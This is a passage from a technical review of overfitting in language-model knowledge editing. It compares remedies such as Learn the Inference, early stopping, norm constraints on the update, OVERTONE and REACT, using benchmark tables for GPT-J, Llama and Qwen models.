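For a subject-keyed edit, though, this describes the problem more than it explains it. If the edit produces the same vector for every relation and the target's probability rises for most of them, the vector evidently promotes the target in general. That still doesn't explain why the search finds such a vector instead of one that later layers use only when the prompt is about a location.

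Ye and colleagues point to the learning rate as a cause of overfitting. ROME and MEMIT use 0.5, and many later editors inherited this setting. In Llama 3.1, this rate produced hidden states that were much longer than normal. The norm limit then shortened them, but they still lay outside the model's usual range. With a rate of 0.01, the hidden states looked normal, the search still reached its goal, and overfitting fell.

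Their experiment is a fairly direct test because it changed only how MEMIT searched for the value, keeping the key and the update formula the same. It does not show whether the length or the direction of the vector matters more, since a slower search can change both. Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation between the length of the edited hidden state and wrong answers about the subject's other properties, but if the norm limit cuts most vectors to a similar relative length, the lengths may vary too little for a correlation to appear.

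Zhang and colleagues also varied how many layers MEMIT edits in GPT-J. With more layers, overfitting tended to decrease and paraphrase scores fell slightly, and they conclude that spreading the change helps. However, they kept the product of the norm limit and the number of layers constant, so the shift could be up to 1.5 times as long as the original hidden state with three layers, but only 0.75 times as long with six. The edits to fewer layers could therefore have overfitted more because their values were longer. MEMIT's poor results on Llama 2 and the newer models are also evidence against a general benefit from using more layers.

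Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes had a similar trade-off. As Zhang and colleagues relaxed the limit, the model learned the fact better but also overfitted more. By the time paraphrase scores were satisfactory, overfitting was severe.

These explanations can all be true at once. When every prompt in the optimization has the same target answer, the search can find a value that promotes the target everywhere. Large steps may make that more likely, and optimizing until the target is almost certain may strengthen the effect. The experiments suggest that the choice of prompts and the learning rate both matter, but they used MEMIT. Nobody has varied the prompts, the stopping point and the learning rate together in ROME to measure how much each contributes.

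### Is a high target probability harmful in itself?

A model can be highly certain of a fact and still answer other questions well. Unedited models can be almost as certain of a true fact as edited models are of their target, as in Hase and colleagues' Space Needle example, and this would not normally be called overfitting.

Gupta and colleagues' results with EMMET also suggest that the model's certainty about edited facts does limited damage on its own. Stopping the search early made the edited facts much less certain, but the model's general abilities after thousands of edits were about the same as without early stopping. With MEMIT and AlphaEdit, early stopping made those abilities last longer. It also improved the edit scores with EMMET, so near-certainty may still interfere with other edits.

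Ye and colleagues present the best evidence that edited models can work around a high target probability. They put EVOKE's multi-hop questions to the same edited models as ordinary chat messages, with no extra instructions, and let the models write full replies. DeepSeek V4 Flash, another language model, then scored how well the replies agreed with the new fact, on a scale that they converted to 0–100:

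| Model | Unedited | After ROME | Overfit rate after ROME, when completing text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.4 | 55.0 | 32.6% |
| Mistral | 5.0 | 64.6 | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4 | 65.8 | 30.2% |

In Qwen 3.5, 56.7% of the replies received the top score and 24.2% received zero, so the model tended to use the new fact either fully or not at all. Of its correct replies, 81.3% stated the first fact before moving on to the second. The unedited model did the same in 75% of its correct replies.

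A high probability for the target is useful when the model writes out its steps. If asked which college Microsoft's founder attended, the edited model can first state that Steve Jobs founded Microsoft and then name the college he attended. When the model has to give the final answer immediately, the same high probability interferes with naming the college. The test by He and colleagues required immediate answers because it placed examples of short, direct answers before each question.

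This is possible only for questions that depend on the edited fact. If someone asks when Microsoft was founded, no step of a correct answer requires "Steve Jobs". ROME and MEMIT overfit most on questions that don't depend on the edited fact, and Ye and colleagues did not include these in the chat test.

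## Changes to the value optimization that reduce overfitting

Some remedies for Editing Overfit add prompts with other answers to the value optimization, or keep the optimization from raising the target's probability close to 1. Others are general precautions against overfitting, several of which leave the value unchanged.

### Four general measures

Zhang and colleagues tested norm constraints, batch editing, multi-layer editing and data augmentation. They state in their abstract that common measures of this kind are ineffective in knowledge editing, but their results support this for only some of the four.

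The norm constraint limits how far fine-tuning can move each weight. In GPT-J, it reduced the target's average probability from 42.51% to 3.28% on multi-hop questions, and from 56.46% to 1.40% on questions about other subjects. Efficacy stayed at 99.81, but the paraphrase score fell from 97.73 to 45.44, so the edit generalized poorly beyond its own prompt.

Zhang and colleagues did not separately test ROME's limit on the length of the shift vector, but a tight limit can make edits fail. When they ran MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, some edits failed with a limit of 0.75 times the length of the original hidden state, so they raised it to 1.25.

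Batch editing hardly changed overfitting, and larger batches slightly worsened the paraphrase score and most of the overfit scores. MEMIT finds each fact's shift vector separately, so batch size does not affect the values, and a larger batch cannot remove the overfitting if the values cause it.

The case for multi-layer editing rests partly on a comparison of MEMIT with ROME. MEMIT overfits less in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J but more in Llama 2. The paraphrase scores suggest another explanation:

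| Model | Paraphrase score, ROME | Paraphrase score, MEMIT | Target on the subject's other relations, ROME | Target on the subject's other relations, MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 96.27 | 92.73 | 35.39% | 22.68% |
| GPT-J | 99.27 | 95.23 | 54.15% | 33.45% |
| Llama 2 | 93.60 | 96.80 | 21.82% | 39.09% |

In each of the three models, the editor with the higher paraphrase score also gave the target more probability on prompts where the target was the wrong answer. Stronger edits may therefore overfit more, regardless of how many layers they change. Three models are too few to establish this, and MEMIT's results with different numbers of layers don't settle it either, because the edits to fewer layers could use longer values.

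Data augmentation with rewordings during the value optimization made overfitting worse, but augmentation with other facts about the subject reduced it on all four tasks.

When the optimization also includes other facts about the subject, the same shift vector has to produce "Paris" after "The Space Needle is located in the city of" and "1962" after "The Space Needle opened in the year", so a vector that promotes "Paris" in every context no longer gives a low loss. It is therefore wrong to call this measure "ineffective", and Zhang and colleagues themselves later call it effective. However, someone has to supply correct facts about every subject and leave out those that the edit should change.

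### Learn the Inference

A language model can often use a new fact without any edit if the prompt states it. Learn the Inference (LTI), the remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose, uses this ability as a guide for the value search. It looks for a shift vector that makes the model process the editing prompt as if it had just read the new fact. For the Space Needle, it works as follows:

1. The unedited model reads "Imagine that the Space Needle is located in the city of Paris", followed by the editing prompt. LTI records the hidden state at the subject's last token in a layer above the edited one, and the model's prediction at the end of the prompt.
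2. The model reads the editing prompt without the added sentence, and the search adds the shift vector d to the edited layer's output at the subject's last token.
3. The search adjusts d to lower the loss

L(d) = w_s KL(h_d ‖ h_context) + w_o KL(P_d ‖ P_context) + w_t L_target

Here h_d and h_context are the subject's hidden states in the two runs, P_d and P_context are the two predictions, and L_target is ROME's target term with its random prefixes. The formula for updating W stays the same.

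The first term, the subject constraint, applies where the model gathers information about the subject, and the second, the output constraint, where it turns that information into an answer. The subject constraint uses layer 30 in GPT-2 XL and layer 15 in GPT-J and Llama 2, though the exact layer matters little. KL divergence compares probability distributions, but the paper doesn't explain how to convert a hidden state into one. The published loss also has no term for ROME's neutral prompt.

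The output constraint affects how certain the edited model becomes. If the unedited model gives "Paris" a probability of 70% after reading the added sentence, the constraint penalizes a higher probability while the target term keeps pushing it up.

The table shows the results without LTI and then with it. All values except the weight and the paraphrase score are average probabilities in percent:

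| Model | Editor | Weight w_t | Target, multi-hop | Correct answer, multi-hop | Target, other relations of the subject | Paraphrase score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 0.15 | 23.32 → 10.08 | 11.76 → 11.03 | 35.39 → 19.05 | 96.27 → 92.10 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 0.125 | 16.75 → 8.05 | 11.92 → 11.40 | 22.68 → 7.39 | 92.73 → 90.16 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 0.0625 | 41.03 → 11.12 | 17.96 → 17.17 | 54.15 → 10.18 | 99.27 → 96.27 |
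| GPT-J | MEMIT | 0.25 | 25.80 → 16.35 | 18.49 → 17.01 | 33.45 → 19.96 | 95.23 → 91.03 |
| Llama 2 | ROME | 0.35 | 21.66 → 15.55 | 24.98 → 23.48 | 21.82 → 14.30 | 93.60 → 89.42 |
| Llama 2 | MEMIT | 0.125 | 30.47 → 14.15 | 22.29 → 21.31 | 39.09 → 9.06 | 96.80 → 91.71 |

On multi-hop questions, adding LTI to ROME on GPT-J lowers the target's probability by about 30 points. The answer that was right before the edit gains about 3 points, and the rest goes to other words. The correct answer becomes slightly less probable in all six cases. Zhang and colleagues argue that overfitting suppresses correct answers, but these averages don't support that for multi-hop questions. The correct answer does beat the target more often in GPT-J after LTI (69.83% of the time instead of 34.91%), but only because the target has become less probable.

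For questions about the subject's other relations, the probability of the correct answer in GPT-J rises from 1.80% to 3.52%, about half of the 6.95% in the unedited model. The edit target still ranks above the correct answer in more than 70% of these questions, compared with about 20% before editing.

LTI's benefit shrinks as the weight of the target term grows. The other two weights are the same in all six cases (0.0625 for the subject constraint and 0.0325 for the output constraint). LTI cuts the target's probability on the subject's other relations by 81% with the smallest target weight but only 34% with the largest, and the other four cases fall in between in order of weight. The models and editors also differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that LTI's benefit depends heavily on how strongly the optimization still rewards the target.

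With LTI, efficacy is 100 in all six cases, and the paraphrase score falls by 2.6 to 5.1 points. The real loss on paraphrases could be larger, as it was with SADR, because the score doesn't measure the size of the margin.

Zhang and colleagues removed the constraints one at a time from ROME with LTI. Removing the output constraint made the results about as bad as plain ROME's, while removing the subject constraint left them worse than with both constraints but still better than plain ROME's. LTI may therefore help mainly by giving the search a less extreme target distribution, rather than by reproducing the model's internal steps. Comparing LTI with a plain search that stops at the same target probability could test this.

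The guide for the subject constraint may also be weak. The model can copy "Paris" directly from the added sentence, so the hidden state at the subject's last token need not contain the new location.

LTI needs no additional facts about the subject, and it did better than ROME with data augmentation on the overfit tasks. But it depends on the model accepting new information in its context. If the unedited model still answers "Seattle" when the added sentence is in the prompt, the output constraint works against the edit. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and note that LTI suits facts with a clear subject, relation and object better than other kinds of knowledge.

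### Stopping when the target ranks first

Gupta and colleagues leave the objective unchanged but stop the search sooner. Under their rule, called most-probable early stopping, the search ends once the target is the most probable next token after every prefix. If the target "Paris" has a probability of 40% and "Seattle" has 35% after the least favorable prefix, the search can stop, whereas ROME's search would continue until "Paris" reached about 95%. Further steps would make the target more probable but could not improve its rank.

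In practice, the rule has a setting for extra steps after the target first ranks first everywhere. On CounterFact, Gupta and colleagues used none or one for EMMET and one or two for MEMIT. The table shows the target's average probability in the edited model without the rule and then with it, for single edits:

| Model | Facts from training | EMMET | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 39% | 98% → 47% | 65% → 14% | 98% → 39% |
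| Llama 2 | 52% | 92% → 59% | 75% → 41% | 84% → 37% |
| Llama 3 | 49% | 99% → 61% | 77% → 41% | 75% → 33% |

With early stopping, the model still gives edited facts somewhat higher probability than facts from training when EMMET makes the edits, but lower probability when MEMIT does. This is probably because MEMIT's update writes only part of the value into the weights, so a value that barely makes the target the most probable output during optimization may no longer do so after the edit. ROME, like EMMET, writes its value exactly, so early stopping should suit ROME better than MEMIT. Early stopping also cut the time for an EMMET edit to Llama 3 from 7.65 seconds to 1.86.

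For long series, Gupta and colleagues made 10,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100 and tested all of them at the end. These are the scores for EMMET without early stopping and then with it:

| Model | Efficacy score | Paraphrase score | Neighborhood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 79.27 → 95.08 | 67.45 → 79.47 | 52.39 → 56.33 |
| Llama 2 | 94.98 → 96.80 | 84.05 → 88.40 | 55.76 → 58.41 |
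| Llama 3 | 85.03 → 92.96 | 75.06 → 86.12 | 49.08 → 55.74 |

After 10,000 edits, many failures probably occur because later edits have damaged earlier ones. Weaker edits do less damage, which may explain why less certain edits survive rewording better. Early stopping does not always improve paraphrase scores, however. In GPT-2 XL, it lowered MEMIT's score from 79.91 to 73.68. On zsRE, it hardly changed EMMET's score in Llama 3 (90.96 to 91.31).

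Stopping early removes much of the margin that lets an edit work when a key receives only part of the shift vector. A single edit may therefore fail more often when the prompt has a long context or uses another name for the subject, and results from these series may not show this. Gupta and colleagues do not report paraphrase scores for single edits, and nobody has tested the stopping rule on EVOKE's tasks.

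### A norm constraint for long series of edits

The same work adds a second change, which concerns the weights rather than the value search. Gupta and colleagues found that the edited matrices grow with every batch of edits. After 10,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3, their norms (the square root of the sum of all squared weights) were more than ten times as large as before. Larger matrices produce longer output vectors, so the five edited layers then accounted for 85% of the total length of the vectors that all attention and MLP components add to the residual stream, leaving the rest of the model with little influence.

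To slow this growth, they add the squared size of the change, λ_n‖W' − W‖², to the quantity that MEMIT's update minimizes. The update becomes

W' = W + R K₁ᵀ (λ_p K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + λ_n I)⁻¹

where K₁ contains the keys of the new facts, R contains the shifts that the layer should add for them, K₀ contains ordinary keys, and λ_p sets how strongly the update protects the outputs for those keys. The only new part is λ_n I, which adds λ_n to each diagonal entry of the matrix before inversion. Without it, the inverse can greatly enlarge components of the keys along directions that ordinary text rarely uses.

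Because they also tested each change alone, one can separate its effect from that of early stopping. After 10,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3, the scores were:

| Version | Efficacy score | Paraphrase score | Neighborhood score | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.68 | 49.29 | 51.31 | 373.48 |
| With early stopping | 65.78 | 57.58 | 50.25 | 560.78 |
| With the norm constraint | 85.72 | 77.08 | 58.45 | 367.46 |
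| With both | 88.77 | 78.19 | 60.07 | 523.61 |

The norm constraint preserves far more of the edits, but only early stopping makes the generated text less repetitive. In Llama 2, both changes improve fluency by about 100 points, and the norm constraint accounts for most of the improvement in general abilities.

This constraint probably wouldn't help ROME much. When Gupta and colleagues added it to EMMET, their editor most similar to ROME, the setting with the best editing results left the paraphrase score about the same (87.20, compared with 87.32 without it) and lowered the neighborhood score from 58.07 to 54.36. A stronger setting lowered the edit scores further without clearly helping general abilities.

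*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* explains the growth through the update formula. The upper bound on the norm rises in proportion to the number of edits if each update does not account for the keys of earlier edits, as in ROME and MEMIT. It rises only logarithmically if the update protects those keys. It stays constant if each step gives the same matrix as writing all the facts so far at once. This requires computing the shift vectors with the original weights. Methods that trim each update afterwards extended the usable series of edits by only a few hundred.

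Edits can be imprecise even when the weights stay stable. After 10,000 single CounterFact edits with the version of MEMIT that matches joint editing, Qwen 3 gave the new answer to 91.3% of the editing prompts, and its general abilities had barely declined. But it kept its original output on only 8.8% of the benchmark's unrelated prompts. That figure had already fallen to 11.3% after the first 1,000 edits.

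### OVERTONE: a smoothed target for each token

The later tokens of a target such as "New York City" need little training, but training with an ordinary loss keeps raising their probability while the first token catches up. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Heterogeneous Token Overfitting in LLM Knowledge Editing*, call this heterogeneous token overfitting. When they edited Llama 2 with LoRA, which trains a small low-rank addition to the weights, the loss on reworded questions kept falling, but the loss on questions that required reasoning from the new fact fell at first and then rose above its starting level.

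Their method, OVERTONE, gives each token its own training target and recalculates it at every step:

1. Take the model's current prediction for the token and remove the words with very low scores, which are mostly noise.
2. Mix the remaining distribution with one that puts all the probability on the correct token, giving the latter a weight of λ.
3. If the correct token is not the most probable one in the mixture, discard the mixture and train towards 100% for the correct token.
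4. Compute the KL divergence of the current prediction from the training target. If it is below a threshold ε, stop training this token for now.

Suppose λ is 0.2 and the model currently gives "Paris" a probability of 50%, "Seattle" 30% and "the" 20%. The mixture is then 60%, 24% and 16%, so the next step trains towards 60% for "Paris" rather than 100%. If the model gave "Paris" only 10% and "Seattle" 70%, "Seattle" would still be ahead in the mixture, by 56% to 28%, so OVERTONE would train towards 100% for "Paris".

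Smoothing alone mostly slows the process. Once "Paris" reaches 60%, the new mixture sets a target of 68%, and so on. Only the threshold in step 4 stops it. With ε = 0.01, training in the example would stop when "Paris" reached about 68%.

An experiment with LoRA edits to Llama 2 supports this reading. On zsRE, OVERTONE raised portability, the score on questions that require reasoning from the new fact, from 23.34 to 61.16, but only to 26.60 without the threshold. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from stopping early. The other parts matter too, since portability reached only 36.32 when the mixture used the unedited model's prediction instead of the current one.

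Liu and colleagues tested OVERTONE with four editors. FT-M fine-tunes one feed-forward layer, and MELO and WISE keep edits in extra weights that a gate switches on. The table gives the zsRE scores without OVERTONE and then with it:

| Model | Editor | Portability | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | FT-M | 54.32 → 57.08 | 99.33 → 96.80 |
| Llama 2 | LoRA | 23.34 → 61.16 | 100.00 → 94.31 |
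| Llama 2 | MELO | 27.11 → 50.36 | 96.77 → 93.31 |
| Llama 2 | WISE | 54.57 → 54.17 | 70.86 → 76.09 |
| Llama 3 | FT-M | 40.43 → 48.63 | 99.75 → 99.75 |
| Llama 3 | LoRA | 26.55 → 51.57 | 100.00 → 98.50 |
| Llama 3 | MELO | 39.63 → 43.08 | 96.84 → 95.77 |
| Llama 3 | WISE | 49.27 → 47.54 | 51.29 → 62.34 |

Editors that had performed badly improved the most. Success on the edited questions stayed the same or rose in every row. LoRA also left unrelated facts intact much more often, with its score rising from 30.44 to 87.20 in Llama 2.

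These experiments compare against ROME and MEMIT but don't apply OVERTONE to either. OVERTONE's loss could in principle replace ROME's target term, which also adds up losses over the target's tokens, but Liu and colleagues leave editors with more specialized losses to future work. A one-token target such as "Paris" has no differences between tokens to correct, so any benefit would have to come from the smoothing and the earlier stop. Portability doesn't directly measure Editing Overfit, because it doesn't show how often the target appears where it is wrong.

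### REACT: a gated shift without a weight change

REACT, from Zhong and colleagues, has no target value to write into W. It changes hidden states while the model runs and leaves the original weights alone. To make Google the creator of the Apple A5 chip, it uses 512 pairs of sentences that are identical except that one names Apple and the other Google. At each layer, principal component analysis condenses the hidden states for these sentences into one pair of vectors, and a trained linear map turns the pair into a direction r. The model then applies

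h' = h + α · sign(hᵀr) · r

where h is the hidden state and α is a learned strength. A separately trained classifier acts as a gate, and if it judges that the edit is not relevant to the prompt, h stays the same. The sign in the formula is a curious choice. If a hidden state already points away from r, the formula pushes it further away. Training could compensate for this, since it rewards the new answer and penalizes changed predictions on unrelated prompts.

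Zhong and colleagues ran REACT on EVOKE alongside other editors, though not ROME. GRACE is useful for comparison because it stores edits in a separate lookup and recognizes only about 1% of rewordings, so on most other prompts it probably behaves much like the unedited model. The average probabilities, in percent, were:

| Model | Method | Target, multi-hop | Correct answer, multi-hop | Target, other relations of the subject | Correct answer, other relations |
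|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | MEMIT | 20.62 | 42.42 | 60.30 | 25.26 |
| Llama 3.1 | GRACE | 1.01 | 32.77 | 13.44 | 56.14 |
| Llama 3.1 | REACT | 0.96 | 30.87 | 0 | 30.02 |
| Qwen 2.5 | MEMIT | 9.29 | 44.02 | 42.65 | 23.33 |
| Qwen 2.5 | GRACE | 1.37 | 36.30 | 13.48 | 36.99 |
| Qwen 2.5 | REACT | 1.11 | 36.40 | 0 | 26.08 |

REACT almost eliminates the target from wrong answers, but it makes the correct answers to questions about the subject's other relations much less probable than GRACE does. If the gate stayed closed for these questions, the two methods should give similar probabilities, so the shift probably still affects these prompts and partly suppresses the right answer along with the target. Zhong and colleagues describe the moderate probabilities as deliberate caution, but giving the right answer less often is still a drawback.

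On CounterFact, REACT produced the new answer for 95.58% of edited prompts and 82.17% of rewordings in Llama 3.1, compared with 99.8% and 52.3% for MEMIT. REACT needs far more preparation than ROME. For each model, the classifier takes 12 GPU-hours to train and the rest of the system takes 40. Halving the number of sentence pairs lowered REACT's success on rewordings to 63.57%.

### The remedies side by side

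These studies use different benchmarks, models and definitions of success, so the figures in the table show each remedy's effect on its own test and cannot be used to rank the remedies. Only LTI and data augmentation with other facts have results for ROME itself on EVOKE.

| Remedy | What it changes | Editors and models tested | Effect on overfitting | Effect on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
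| Limit on each weight | How far fine-tuning can move the weights | Fine-tuning on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2 | Much lower target probability on most overfit tasks | Score falls to between 22 and 46 |
| Batch editing | How many facts the update writes at once | MEMIT | Little change | Slightly worse with larger batches |
| Multi-layer editing | How many layers share the change | MEMIT on GPT-J | Tends to fall with more layers, but the limit on the value changed too | Slightly worse |
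| Rewordings in the search | Prompts for the value | MEMIT | Worse on all four EVOKE tasks | Better |
| Other facts about the subject in the search | Prompts for the value | MEMIT and ROME | With MEMIT, better on all four EVOKE tasks | Not discussed |
| LTI | Loss for the value | ROME and MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2 | Target loses 28% to 73% of its probability on multi-hop questions | Score falls by 2.6 to 5.1 points |
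| Early stopping | When the value search ends | EMMET, MEMIT and AlphaEdit on GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 and Llama 3 | Less certainty on edited prompts, no test on EVOKE | After 10,000 CounterFact edits, higher in eight of nine cases |
| Norm constraint on the update | How the editor writes the values | Mainly MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 and Llama 3 | No test on EVOKE | With MEMIT, 1 to 28 points higher after 10,000 CounterFact edits |
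| OVERTONE | Training target for each token | FT-M, LoRA, MELO and WISE on Llama 2 and Llama 3 | No test on EVOKE, zsRE portability higher in six of eight cases | Up to 5.7 points lower on zsRE, but higher with WISE |
| REACT | Hidden states while the model runs | Its own system on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 | Target probability near zero on EVOKE's multi-hop and subject questions | 82% to 83% success on CounterFact |
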